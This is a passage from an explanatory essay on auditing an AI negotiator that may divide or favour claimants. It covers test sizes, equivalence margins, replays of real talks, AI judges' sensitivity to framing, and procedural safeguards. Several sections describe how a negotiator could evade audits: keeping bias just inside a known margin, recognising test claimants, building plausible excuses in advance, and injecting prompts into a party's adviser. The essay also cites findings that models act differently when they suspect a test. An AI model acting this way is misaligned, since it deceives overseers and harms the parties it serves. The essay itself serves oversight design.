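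The auditor can detect this by comparing the two claimants within each case. If the negotiator chose independently for each claimant, the two would hear different figures in about half the cases. A negotiator that is dividing them will give them different figures every time. Independent choices would produce different figures in ten out of ten cases only about once in a thousand tests, so a small test is enough if the negotiator is this consistent. The auditor must play both claimants in the same case, because testing them separately would not reveal the pattern.

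The auditor needs to test for the order in which the parties write as well as for their identity. This can be done by running each case again with the order reversed. If the lower figure still goes to whoever writes first, it depends on order, but if it goes to the same named party as before, it depends on identity.

### How many conversations a test needs

For a yes-or-no measure, such as whether a claimant signs, the number of conversations needed in each group is approximately

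n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true rates in the two groups. The figure 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 sets the test's power, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists, at 80%. The formula assumes the groups are independent.

The auditor needs about 115 conversations in each group to detect a difference as large as 40% against 23%, and about 1,560 in each to detect 50% against 45%. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of conversations needed. The bank study had only enough visits to detect differences of about 15 to 20 percentage points or more, and the CFPB acknowledged that the study could have missed smaller ones.

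Matching can reduce these numbers, but only if the two members of a pair get the same result more often than two unmatched parties would. Suppose the result favours one group in 21% of pairs, the other in 4%, and neither in 75%. The gap is still 17 points, but the auditor needs only about 65 pairs, or 130 conversations instead of 230.

An auditor with access to a copy of an AI negotiator could quickly run 3,000 conversations, which would be impossible with a human mediator. A negotiation between states is so unusual that even 50 realistic variations would be hard to write.

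### Why finding no difference is not enough

Suppose the auditor runs 50 conversations per group, and 25 claimants sign in each. The observed difference is zero, but the 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −20 to +20 percentage points. A test this size would often fail to detect a negotiator that gives one region a large advantage, so an operator who wanted a clean report could pay for a small test.

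To show that two groups get the same treatment, the auditor has to assume their treatment differs unless the data show otherwise. Before testing, it sets an equivalence margin, the largest difference it will count as no difference. It concludes that the treatment is equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. Researchers usually use a 90% interval for this test, which keeps the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence at 5% or less.

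If the true rates are both 50% and the margin is five points, the auditor needs about 1,710 conversations per group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. The interval then extends about 2.8 points on either side of the observed difference, so the auditor can show equivalence only if the observed difference is smaller than 2.2 points.

| Aim | True rates | Conversations per group |
|---|---|---|
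| Detect a difference | 40% and 23% | 115 |
| Detect a difference | 50% and 45% | 1,560 |
| Show that the difference is under 5 points | 50% and 50% | 1,710 |
| Show that the difference is under 5 points | 50% and 47% | 7,700 |

The last row shows that even a small real difference within the margin makes equivalence much harder to establish. An honest operator therefore has a reason to bring the difference as close to zero as possible.

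Statistics can't determine how wide the margin should be. In the example, B loses an average of 16.7 million by holding out alone, so raising the chance of that outcome by five percentage points costs B about 0.8 million on average. A five-point margin may be acceptable for the order of paragraphs in a letter, but it is generous for a decision of this size.

With a large sample, two groups can be both significantly different and equivalent within a chosen margin. Suppose the signing rates are 50% and 47%, with 10,000 conversations per group. The 90% interval for the difference runs from about 1.8 to 4.2 percentage points, which excludes zero but lies inside a five-point margin. An auditor should report both results, because reporting only that the groups are equivalent would hide a consistent advantage for one region.

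### How a negotiator could stay inside a known margin

A negotiator that knows the margin can keep its bias within it, most simply by favouring one region by four points instead of ten. With 5,000 claimants in each region, 200 people would then decide differently because of where they live, and the negotiator would still pass as fair in a large enough test. It could set the gap accurately, since it may hold more conversations in a week than the auditor can run in a year.

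It could also choose which 200 people to affect. If it treats 96% of the disfavoured region exactly as it treats the other region, and concentrates on the 4% who are closest to changing their minds, the average difference is still four points, but each of those people might lose as much as B does. Present systems can't predict individuals well enough to do this. To detect it, the auditor should test claimants with close decisions as a separate group and apply the margin to that group. If the negotiator sways nearly all of them, a few dozen conversations will be enough to detect it.

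The negotiator could also spread the favouritism over many measures, keeping each difference below five points. For example, it could be slightly more likely to attach a caveat, send a letter late or omit a helpful comparison when it deals with one region. Besides checking how large each difference is, an auditor could count how many point in the same direction, as the CFPB did with its survey items. But the items in such a count overlap, so it is better to combine them in advance into a single score with its own, narrower margin.

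Differences in opposite directions can also cancel out. A negotiator might favour one region in large claims and the other in small ones, so that the overall averages match. Breaking the results down by claim size would reveal this, but each subgroup needs its own sample and adds to the number of comparisons. The auditor can't check every subgroup, so it should start with those where the company has the most to gain.

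Keeping the margin and some of the measures secret would make all of these strategies harder. The auditor could publish the general standard, draw up a long list of measures, and pick a few at random for each test. But an honest operator can't fix a fault it doesn't know the auditor is measuring, and it may object to failing a test whose criteria it never saw. The auditor can reduce both problems by disclosing the measures after each test and drawing new ones for the next.

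None of the three audits was designed to test a system that was trying to pass. They found differences that nobody had asked the models to produce and that the models had no known reason to hide, so their success doesn't show that the same methods would catch deliberate favouritism. A negotiator that recognised the auditor's claimants could treat them all alike and show favouritism only among real ones, and the audit would then miss it even with a very narrow margin.

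## Judging the record of one real negotiation

A negotiator that treats an auditor's invented claimants alike may still have favoured someone in a real case. After a real negotiation, the auditor can demand every message the negotiator exchanged with A and B. These messages show how the negotiator behaved when real money was at stake. But the auditor has only one conversation with each claimant, so it has no groups to average.

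### Why one difference proves little

Two real claimants with the same injury differ in wealth, temperament, legal advice and much else. Each message also responds to what the claimant wrote before it. Suppose A had asked whether anyone with a similar claim had received less than 80 million, and B had asked about the best result so far. The negotiator would then have been answering their questions when it quoted 50 million to A and 110 million to B. Or the negotiator might have noticed that A couldn't afford to lose in court, and mentioned the lower settlement as a warning. A negotiator that wanted to divide the claimants could have sent the same messages.

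A rough calculation shows that the evidence is weak. A negotiator that picked settlements at random would give the claimants different figures half the time, so seeing different figures only doubles the odds that the negotiator is dividing the claimants. An auditor who began with a 10% suspicion should raise it to 18%. This record covers only one case, whereas the same finding in ten separate cases would raise the chance to 99%.

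Finding more differences between the same two conversations helps less than it seems to. Suppose the negotiator also ticked A's acceptance box, described A's offer as a gain and wrote to A more warmly. If all four differences were independent evidence of the same strength, together they would multiply the odds by 16. But they could all have one innocent cause, such as an anxious first message from A that made the negotiator want to reassure A.

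### Lining up the two conversations

The auditor can still learn a good deal by working through the record in a fixed order:

1. Secure all the messages with their times, the negotiator's instructions, the files it had at each point, and a frozen copy of the model.
2. Make a table with a row for each term, and for each fact that bears on the decision. Copy every relevant passage into its row, along with whatever the claimant had written just before. Sorting by time instead would hide differences, because A may hear about a right in the first message and B in the fifth.
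3. List every number, comparison and default in each row, and count the caveats attached to signing and to holding out.
4. List the omissions. A fact that only one claimant heard will stand out in the table, but one that the negotiator kept from both will not, so the auditor has to check the negotiator's files as well.
5. Ask the negotiator for a reason for each difference, before it learns which replays will follow.
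6. Replay the talks with the identities exchanged.

Suppose A wrote first, and B wrote two days later, after A had signed. Part of the table might look like this:

| | Conversation with A | Conversation with B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum offered | 80 million | 80 million |
| Claimant's question | Is the offer fair? | How does it compare with other settlements? |
| Earlier settlement mentioned | 50 million | 110 million |
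| Earlier settlement left out | 110 million | 50 million |
| Other claimant's decision | Not mentioned (B was undecided) | Not mentioned (A had signed) |

An auditor can catch the selective comparison by listing the numbers and omissions. The files show that the negotiator knew about both settlements when it wrote to each claimant, so the auditor can conclude, without a theory of framing or proof of intent, that neither claimant had all the relevant information.

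The difference in the last row is easier to miss because the two conversations look the same. The negotiator withheld information from B that it could not yet have told A, and only the dates show this. This omission caused most of the harm because it left B to fight alone.

When the auditor asks for reasons, the negotiator might reply that A sounded worried and needed reassurance, while B had asked about other settlements. B's question explains why B heard about a settlement, but not why B heard about only one of the two. The negotiator might add that A wanted the signing kept confidential. The auditor can look for that request in A's messages.

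### Replaying the talks

In an identity swap, A writes second and asks B's question. The auditor can also change only the order in which the parties write, or only their questions. The table shows which settlement A would hear about in each replay, depending on what the negotiator was responding to. In the real talks, A heard about the 50 million settlement.

| What decides the figure | Identities exchanged | Order exchanged | Questions exchanged |
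|---|---|---|---|
| Who the claimant is | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Who writes first | 110 | 110 | 50 |
| What the claimant asks | 110 | 50 | 110 |

The identity swap reveals favouritism towards a particular person, but the other two replays are needed to distinguish a plan to divide the claimants by order from a reply to a question. Each replay needs many runs, because a model may answer the same message differently each time. Even then, the replays show what the negotiator tends to do and don't quite prove why it acted as it did in the real negotiation.

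If the negotiator's first answer changes in a replay, the claimant's real second message may no longer make sense. The auditor can avoid this by giving the negotiator the real conversation up to a disputed message, with the parties' details swapped, and having it write only that message. OpenAI compares its own models in a similar way. According to *How we measure alignment*, it removes identifying details from real conversations and has different models continue from the same point. However, the earlier messages remain in the replay. If the negotiator had already begun to flatter A, a copy may keep flattering whoever now has A's place, so it is worth starting replays at several points, including the first message.

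A replay may not show how a negotiator behaves with real parties because, OpenAI reports, models are getting better at recognising tests. The UK AI Security Institute warns more generally, in its December 2026 post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Starting a replay from a real conversation reduces the artificial cues but doesn't remove them. OpenAI warns that when another model has to simulate the responses of software tools, inconsistencies in those responses can reveal that the conversation is a replay.

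If a negotiator suspects that a replay is a test, it is hard to predict which way the result will be distorted. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six OpenAI models respected warnings in a test and in similar real programming work. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases, compared with 5% to 24% of the real ones. They respected warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often in the test. They succeeded in 61% of the attempts in which they correctly guessed what the test was for, but in only 23% of those in which they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. A negotiator that recognises a replay might likewise become fairer if it thinks the auditor is checking for fairness, or more slanted if it thinks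 the auditor is measuring persuasion. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so such tests have some value, but a replay that shows no slant shouldn't be enough to clear a negotiator.

### The claimants as judges

Someone must still decide whether the remaining differences in wording, order and emphasis favour one side. The claimants can't easily judge this, because each saw only one conversation, and few people in the bookshop experiment noticed that a chatbot was steering them. If the auditor shows them both conversations afterwards, they will already know the outcome, and B will find it easy to read every sentence as manipulative. An outside expert has neither problem but can't read 10,000 pairs of conversations, whereas a language model can.

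### How rewording changes models' own choices

An AI judge may also be sensitive to wording, since rewording a problem can change what models choose for themselves. In one large experiment, reported in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) described to models an imaginary vote in which every living person must choose between two options. Those who pick the safe option survive, while those who pick the risky one die if fewer than half of people pick it.

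The first wording described the vote from the individual's side and opened with the guarantee that anyone who picks the safe option survives. The second described what happens to everyone. If most people pick the safe option, those who picked the risky one die, and if most pick the risky one, everyone survives. Wang and Zhang gave each wording to 82 models from 11 families, 20 times per model, always in a fresh session. The models picked the risky option in 4.3% of trials with the first wording and 68.8% with the second. The table gives the results for six of the families.

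| Family | Risky option, first wording | Risky option, second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0% | 100% |
| Llama | 0% | 85% |
| Claude | 0% | 71% |
| GPT | 9% | 71% |
| Gemini | 0% | 38% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 35% |

Of the 11 families, only DeepSeek showed no statistically significant change. The effect was also much smaller in trials where the model's reasoning was visible, at about 25 points compared with 76 in the others. The two sets of trials probably came largely from different models, so this difference doesn't prove that reasoning makes a model less sensitive to wording.

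The two wordings are not quite equivalent, although Wang and Zhang treat them as if they were. The second leaves readers to infer that the safe option is always safe, and doesn't cover an exact tie. Incomplete descriptions caused part of the effect in the disease problem, and may have done so here. The choice also has no correct answer. The only reason to pick the risky option is to help protect others who pick it, and a reader could reasonably take the second wording as a hint that many people will.

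The models in this experiment were also making their own choice rather than judging a message to someone else. A judge can be influenced by a phrase and still point it out, but one that finds B's letter persuasive for the same reason B did may not notice anything in it that needs explaining.

Defaults and suggestions can influence models too. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) had eight models play a game that people had already played. Players choose one of several baskets of prizes, and can pay to look at parts of a basket first. When one basket was the default, people took it 88% of the time, and GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini took it almost every time. Accepting the default did the models no harm, because it had the most prizes and was usually a good choice.

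An early suggestion was a better test, because the game picked the suggested basket at random and revealed only its largest entry. People followed the suggestion 37% of the time, while the models followed it 62% to 99% of the time and all earned less than people did. Asking the models to reason step by step or showing them examples of human play didn't solve the problem. The newest of these models dates from early 2025, so current ones may be less easily swayed.

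### How the auditor words the question

How the auditor words a question can also influence the verdict. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, found that the results of tests for bias against social groups in models depended on how the tester worded the questions. In one test, a model reads about two people from different groups and has to say which one fits a description. The text doesn't contain enough information to tell, so the right answer is "unknown". Across eight small open models, the measured bias was about twice as large on average when the description was negative.

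Rewording could even change which group a model favoured. In a set of yes-or-no decisions about people, Gemma 3 12B favoured non-binary people over men when "yes" was the favourable answer, and did the reverse when "no" was. A tester who used only one wording would have found only one of these biases.

Lim and colleagues had the model restate each question in the opposite way, write a guideline for answering both versions fairly, and then revise its first answer. This cut the gap between wordings by 92% on the test with the two people. It helped Llama 3.1 8B less on a test of harmful requests, where the gap fell from 3.1 to 1.7 percentage points.

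An auditor can do this by asking the judge which claimant the negotiator treated better, then asking a fresh copy of the judge which it treated worse. If both name the same claimant, the auditor should discard the verdict. The auditor should also reword the rest of the instructions, because *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that the majority verdict on several of ten questions changed between two sets of instructions that differed in style but not in meaning.

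A leading question is riskier still. The models in *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) went along with an explicit slant in the prompt far more often than chance, but much less often with an implicit one. An auditor who asks a model to show how the negotiator favoured A will probably get an argument that the negotiator did, whether or not that is true. The judge should also score each conversation without seeing earlier scores, because *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that seeing them compromises the judge's independence.

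### Telling the judge to look for framing

An experiment in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) gives a reason for caution about explaining framing to the judge and asking it to look for it. Bose gave the disease problem to gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. When the prompt presented the problem as a routine task, the model nearly always chose the sure option, and the wording made a difference of only two percentage points. When the prompt announced a study of framing, the difference was 62 points, and on an invented problem of the same form it was 79.

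The model may have been imitating the well-known result of such studies. Bose tested one model with one problem of each type, and didn't ask it to find framing in anyone else's messages. But if the word "framing" can lead a model to produce the effect, it might also lead a judge to report the effect when both letters are fair.

The judge's explanation is a poor safeguard against bias. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose the better of two texts, each with an irrelevant label, and then swapped the labels. Labels dating one text to 2025 and the other to 1950 shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points on factual answers, and Claude 3 Haiku's by 71 points on creative writing. Neither model ever mentioned the dates in its reasons. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned them about half the time on factual answers, but the labels still shifted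 their choices by more than 30 points. An auditor should therefore remove the claimants' names, the dates and the outcome before a judge reads the messages for slant. The check for omissions, which needs the dates, can come first.

None of these experiments measured how well a model can detect slant when comparing two conversations, so the auditor has to measure it. One way is to write many pairs of fair messages, slant one message in half of the pairs, and count how often the judge flags a slant. Suppose it flags 80% of the slanted pairs and 20% of the fair ones. A flag then multiplies the odds of a slant by four, which would raise a 10% probability to 31%. These rates apply only to the kinds of slant the auditor thought to plant. If the judge flags a superhuman negotiator's subtler slants no more often than it flags fair messages, a flag is not evidence of those slants.

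### Reasons that an auditor cannot check

The auditor can check some of the negotiator's reasons against the record, such as a claim that B asked about the highest award. Other reasons depend on predictions, for example that B would have taken the lower figure as a threat and stopped listening. A negotiator that understands people better than the auditor could be right about this, and the auditor would have no way to tell. Rejecting every such reason would catch some excuses, but it would also penalise a negotiator for being good at explaining things.

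A superhuman negotiator could also create a good reason in advance for what it says. If it wants B to hear about the 110 million, it can wait until B asks a question that the figure naturally answers, or lead B towards asking one. Its answer is then a genuine reply, and it would give A the same one in a replay that starts just before that message, so the auditor would find nothing wrong. To detect the plan, the auditor would have to work out what led B to ask the question, and in a long conversation there are many innocent explanations.

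Current models already defend their actions with bad reasons. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated re-runs of a real security incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that the people it attacked were not real. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers could see that the reasons were invalid, but a more capable system might give reasons with no visible flaw.

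One check doesn't require the auditor to understand the negotiator's reason. The auditor gives a fresh copy of the negotiator a false record, in which A heard about the 110 million and B about the 50 million, and asks it to explain the choice. If it defends the false record as convincingly as the real one, its explanation of the real record is no evidence of fairness, because it would have given a convincing explanation either way. But a negotiator that suspects the record is false can defeat the check by explaining it weakly.

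## Limiting the negotiator's freedom to present terms differently

Tests and records become less reliable as the negotiator gets better at hiding its aims. The parties or a regulator can instead restrict how the negotiator communicates, which doesn't require anyone to decide what counts as equivalent presentation. Labels and warnings hardly changed what people chose in the bookshop experiment, so the rules below change the procedure instead of relying on the parties to be careful. The table lists them from lightest to heaviest.

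| Rule | What it blocks | What still gets through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| State each term as a gain and as a loss | One-sided gain-or-loss wording | Anchors, order, tone | Longer text |
| Require an active choice | Ticked boxes, acceptance by silence | Everything else in the letter | People who never reply may lose out |
| Waiting period before signature | Deadline pressure, part of an anchor's pull | Missing facts | Speed |
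| One fixed form for all offers | Differences between written offers | Talk around the form, the form's own slant | Useful explanation |
| Each party reads the other's messages | Different facts for different parties | Different responses to the same facts | Confidentiality |
| Joint sessions only | All private messages | A common wording that suits one party | Candour |
| Each party's own adviser restates offers | The negotiator's wording, order and tone | Facts the adviser never receives, the adviser's own slant | Money, direct contact |

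### Stating gains and losses together

The lightest rule would require the negotiator to tell both claimants that signing guarantees 80 million and gives up a one-in-three chance of 110 million. It would also have to tell them that holding out could bring 30 million more than signing or, if the other claimant hasn't signed, 16 million less.

In *Political Preference Formation* (2004), the political scientist James Druckman tested whether opposing frames cancel out. He gave people choices like the disease problem. Those who read only one version showed the usual framing effect. The effect shrank greatly or vanished among people who read the whole problem in both wordings, one after the other. Druckman also had some people discuss the problem in small groups before choosing. Discussion similarly weakened the effect when the group included people who had read each version, but the effect remained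 stronger in groups whose members had all read the same one.

DeKay's replication, *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, suggests that the details of the rule matter. With the standard descriptions, participants chose the risky option 23.8% of the time in the gain version and 47.5% in the loss version. When both options stated their good and bad outcomes, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%, so the gap fell from about 24 percentage points to 10. In the disease problem, DeKay's complete gain version described people only as saved or not saved, and the loss version described them only as dying or not dying. Druckman's participants saw both kinds of wording. The rule should therefore require both gain and loss wording, as well as both outcomes.

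It also needs to cover the choice of comparison. The negotiator could tell A that 80 million is 30 million more than a similar claimant received, and then that that claimant received 30 million less. This states the comparison both ways, but the negotiator still hasn't told A about the settlement at 110 million.

Readers may dislike seeing both framings together. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) held focus groups on statements such as an 80% chance that exposure to a substance is within the safe level, or a 20% chance that it exceeds that level. No group had a majority that preferred a statement combining both framings, according to EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. The groups were small, and EFSA tested alternative framings of only one statement. The wording people prefer may also differ from the wording that helps them judge.

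### Requiring an active choice

If each claimant has to tick either "accept" or "refuse", the negotiator can't tick a box for one of them or treat silence as consent. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) provides some evidence that disclosing a default isn't enough. In its simulated car-rental market, language models played the customers, the customers' assistants and six sellers. The contract included a pre-ticked add-on costing up to $12, which the seller billed unless the customer cancelled it online before a deadline stated deep in the agreement. Customers without an assistant read at least one seller's small print on 82.5% of days but cancelled in time on only 36% of rentals.

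Requiring a choice disadvantages people who don't get round to making one. On about one day in six, a customer without an assistant ended up with no car, often because it used up its free hours without finishing a booking. A claimant who never replies would be in a similar position if the other claimant had signed. Not replying always has some consequence, so the rule has to make that consequence the same for everyone.

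The rule should also require that accepting and refusing take the same steps. When sellers in the simulation made customers cancel by phone, even customers with an assistant cancelled no more than 13% of rentals in time.

### Making the parties wait

A compulsory delay before signing removes the pressure of a Friday deadline. It should also weaken defaults, since White and colleagues found that some defaults worked best when people had little time to decide. It is less clear whether a delay weakens anchors.

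Yoon and Fong (2019), in *Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments*, asked students whether they would buy items such as a cordless mouse at a randomly drawn price, and then asked for the most they would pay. The researchers carried out some of the decisions with real money. Each extra dollar in the random price raised what students would pay by 24 cents. The effect dropped sharply within a week but levelled off, and eight weeks later it was still 14 cents.

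Forgetting the random price didn't seem to reduce its influence. Students who could recall it after four or eight weeks were no more influenced by it than those who couldn't. In a second experiment, with 628 people online, some participants saw the random prices but didn't state their own until a week later. They were influenced about as much as people who had stated a price both at the start and a week later, so the effect didn't persist just because people wanted to stay consistent with an earlier answer.

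In the case of the two claimants, even partial fading could be enough to change B's decision. The prospect-theory formula used earlier implies that B refuses 80 million only if B's reference point is above about 104 million. If a week's wait lowered it from 110 million to 100 million, B would sign. However, Yoon and Fong measured anchors, not reference points, and B can reread the letter every day that week. Waiting also wouldn't give B a fact B never received, such as A's signature.

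A delay favours one side over the other. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, ran an online experiment with 1,250 people in which one person proposed to another how to split ten units, either equally or eight to two. If the second person refused, both got nothing. Twenty-four hours after responding, the second person had an unexpected chance to change their answer.

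| Payment | Refused an 8:2 split at first | Refused after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Cash, one euro per unit | 42.6% | 39.4% |
| Lottery tickets for prizes of €500 | 27.7% | 20.5% |

The fall was statistically significant only with the lottery, which Oechssler and colleagues used to imitate high stakes. On those figures, an unfair offer was worth 5.8 units on average to the proposer before the delay and 6.4 after it, while an equal split was worth about 5. People who accept after calming down may be making a better decision, since refusing left them with nothing. But a company that makes low offers would have reason to welcome a waiting period.

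The delay must end on the same day for both claimants, or the negotiator could use it to treat them differently. The negotiator should also be barred from sending further private messages during the delay, because otherwise it could spend the week repeating the comparison. The delay mainly hurts a claimant who needs the money at once.

### Using one form for every offer

American mortgage lenders have long used standard forms. In a study for the US Federal Trade Commission, Lacko and Pappalardo compared the forms then in use with a prototype, testing 819 recent mortgage customers in 12 locations. The existing forms failed to convey key costs to many customers, and the prototype significantly improved customers' recognition of those costs.

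The designer of a form can greatly affect how well people compare terms. An excerpt in Public Citizen's *Stark et al. on Mortgage Disclosures* describes an experiment in which people tried to identify the cheaper of two loans. With the official form, 44% succeeded, which the researchers describe as chance level. With the researchers' redesigned form, 74% did. They criticised the official form for giving much less prominence to the annual percentage rate, which combines interest with certain fees. Giving every borrower the same official form treated them alike but left many unable to compare loans.

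A fixed form also loses much of its value if the negotiator can comment freely on the terms. In *Ineffective in Any Form* (2013), researchers tracked the eye movements of students reading home loan disclosures. An experimenter first told them either that the interest rate was 3.875% or that the monthly payment was $1,960. Both figures were true but temporary, because the rate could later rise to 8.875%. The researchers counted how many students looked at the figure they had heard but never at the entries showing that it could rise.

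| Condition | Looked only at the confirming figure |
|---|---|
| Older forms | 31% |
| Improved form | 19% |
| Improved form, with conversation | 45% |

The difference between the forms was not statistically significant overall. The improved form clearly helped students who had heard the interest rate, reducing the share among them from 29% to 4%. It didn't help those who had heard the monthly payment, possibly because the maximum payment was further away on the page.

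Conversation impaired reading more. When the experimenter chatted about a set list of topics while students read, the share who correctly recalled the maximum interest rate fell from 38% to 12%. Written comments on the loan changed from mostly negative to mostly positive, although it was a poor loan. Each experiment had only about 40 to 50 undergraduates, with no loan at stake. Still, a negotiator could do the same by telling B a true figure just before the form arrives and then keeping up a friendly conversation while B reads. The rule should require the negotiator to send the form first and stay silent while the party reads.

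A form that bars comparisons removes both the 50 million and the 110 million for the two claimants. Suppose it lists the sum, the payment date, the rights a claimant gives up, the possible results of holding out, and whether the other claimant has signed. If both claimants then judge every outcome as a gain from zero, signing has a value of 47.3 under the formula and holding out has a value of 46.8. Both sign, and both would accept anything above about 79.0 million, so the gap of about 2.5 million between their lowest acceptable sums disappears.

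Barring comparisons also deprives both claimants of true and relevant information. The form could instead list every known settlement in order of date, which would leave the negotiator no choice about which to mention. Explanations are harder to replace, because a claimant with no lawyer may need to ask what a word on the form means. One compromise is to let the negotiator answer questions in writing and send each answer to both claimants.

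### Letting each party read the other's messages

If A and B can read each other's correspondence, A learns about the 110 million and B learns about the 50 million. If each then takes the average, 80 million, as the reference point, both would sign, as in the earlier calculation. They might not average the figures, and someone who wants a day in court could dismiss the 50 million as the work of a bad lawyer, but both would start from the same facts. If the rule also covers the claimants' replies, B sees that A has signed and learns that holding out would mean fighting alone.

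This rule fails if A signs before the negotiator writes to B, because A will then read about the 110 million too late. The negotiator therefore has to write to both claimants at the same time, or the rule needs a waiting period.

Druckman's results support this approach, because each party would read the offer in the other's frame as well as its own. But the participants had nothing to gain from misunderstanding each other, whereas a party to a bitter dispute may read the other side's letters mainly to find something to use against them.

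Letting each party read the other's exchanges with the negotiator reduces confidentiality. A may have told the negotiator about a debt that makes A desperate to settle, and wouldn't have done so if B could read it. If A and B are in a dispute with each other, such an admission could ruin A's position. The negotiator could share only its own messages, with the confidences removed, but its answers often reveal what a party asked. Someone must also decide what to remove, and unless an outsider does this, the negotiator regains some discretion.

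Openness can also help a negotiator that is trying to divide the claimants. The negotiator could sign the most eager claimant first and use that signature to put pressure on the rest. Giving everyone equal terms limits the harm but doesn't remove this pressure.

### Holding joint sessions only

A ban on private contact goes further, because it leaves no separate messages to compare. An AI mediator could still operate under such a ban, since the one Hale and Gratch tested worked in a chat that both sides could read. But private talks let parties admit what they would accept, which can reveal a deal neither would propose in front of the other. Some delegations also refuse to meet each other, and a company with 10,000 claimants can't put them all in one conversation.

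This heavier rule may work less well against framing than the previous one. Mixed groups resisted framing in Druckman's experiment because their members had read different versions. In a joint session everyone hears the same version, as in the groups where the framing effect was stronger. Unless the parties bring opposing frames of their own, a joint session evens out the negotiator's influence but doesn't reduce it much.

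### When a common wording suits one party

Even an identical message can affect two parties differently, as the sentence about COVID-19 did in the air cargo case. A negotiator that can foresee such reactions can get the effect it wants by choosing a single wording and sending it to both parties.

Suppose A has a friend who settled a similar claim for 50 million, and B's cousin won 110 million. The negotiator learns this in conversation and wants A to come out ahead. It proposes a short form with no comparisons and no line about who has signed. Each claimant compares the offer with the one figure they already know, so A signs and B holds out alone. A form listing both settlements might have led both to sign. The negotiator has favoured A through its choice of form, even though both claimants would have received the same form either way.

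The choice of a common language can also favour one party, because the other may have to bargain in a language it knows less well. The order of topics in a joint session can have the same effect if, just before a vote, the negotiator raises a subject that one party finds painful.

The best protection is to take the choice of presentation away from the negotiator. Someone else can write the form before the negotiator knows who the parties are. Such a form may still suit one party, but only by luck. If the case is too unusual for a ready-made form, each party could approve a few drafts and an outsider could pick one at random. An auditor could also test the drafts on readers who resemble each party, though this has the same limits as any test that uses stand-ins. None of this works for live speech, since nobody can approve every sentence of a conversation in advance.

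### Giving each party its own adviser

Under the strictest rule, the negotiator's messages go to an adviser who works for the party, and the party sees only the adviser's restatement of the offer. This removes the negotiator's wording, order and tone. The adviser can also remove a comparison the negotiator made or add one the negotiator left out. Using an adviser costs money, slows every exchange and prevents the party from questioning the negotiator directly.

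Huang and Xiao's simulation offers some evidence that advice alone can be enough. An assistant that could summarise the contract, recommend a plan and set reminders, but not cancel add-ons, raised the share cancelled in time from 36% to 93%. Giving it the power to cancel raised this only to 97%.

The main experiment tested what happens when half the customers have an assistant and the sellers adapt. When sellers couldn't change their prices or fees, customers with an assistant that could act saved $13.70 a day. Once sellers adapted, the saving fell to $8.70. Of that, $5.00 came from lower bills and $3.70 from completing a booking instead of paying for taxis. The sellers raised their daily rates by an average of $4.40 and cut their fees.

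Economic theory suggests that customers without assistants should pay more as a result, because they face the higher rate and still incur the fees. A simpler version of the market, with no language models, predicted that they would pay $3.60 more a day. In the full simulation they paid $0.40 more a day, with an uncertainty range from $0.60 less to $1.30 more. When a seller dropped a fee, it did so for everyone, which protected customers who would never have cancelled it.

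The result depended on the sellers. With a second family of models in every role, customers without assistants saved $4.70 a day. Huang and Xiao also told the sellers in six markets that a pricing tool would set their fees, and the share of cases in which a seller charged no fees rose from 19% to 89%. Customers with assistants then saved only about half as much, because restricting the sellers had already removed many of the fees that the assistants had helped customers avoid.

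The customers were language models that read far more small print than people do. Huang and Xiao cite field studies in which at most 1% of shoppers opened a licence agreement. More importantly, the sellers, unlike the negotiator, never knew who had an assistant, so they had to set the same fees for everyone. A negotiator that talks to each claimant can soon tell which one has an adviser and steer only the other. A rule that covers only some parties could therefore leave the rest worse off. Unequal advisers create a milder form of the same problem, as they did in Anthropic's staff market.

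Advisers also bring their own framing. A cautious lawyer may dwell on the risk of losing in court, while one who would earn more from a trial may dwell on the 110 million. Anchors and gain-or-loss wording influence human professionals, and AI models are sensitive to framing too, so some of the negotiator's slant may remain after an adviser restates the offer. This is a reason to choose advisers carefully, but it doesn't defeat the rule, which is meant to stop the negotiator from choosing how each party sees the offer. An adviser's own slant gives the negotiator that control only if the negotiator can select or predict it.

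An AI adviser could make B's response easier for the negotiator to predict. The negotiator can't test its letters on B, but if B's adviser is a product that anyone can use, the negotiator can try thousands of letters on the same model and keep the one that the model restates most discouragingly. It still has to guess how B will respond to that restatement. It could also attempt prompt injection against the adviser.

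Splitting the adviser's work between two copies of the model would make both tactics harder. The first copy would read the negotiator's letter and enter the sums, dates and rights in a fixed form, and the second would see only the form and explain it to the party. Little of the negotiator's phrasing would reach the second copy, though the first might still omit a fact or enter it wrongly. Keeping the choice of model and its instructions private would make rehearsal less accurate.

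Restating the terms cannot supply a fact that the adviser never received. But A's and B's advisers could compare the facts the negotiator had given them, without sharing anything their clients had confided, and would quickly discover both settlements and A's signature. This arrangement suits claimants against the same company, but it would be dangerous in procurement, where advisers to rival bidders could use the same channel to fix prices.
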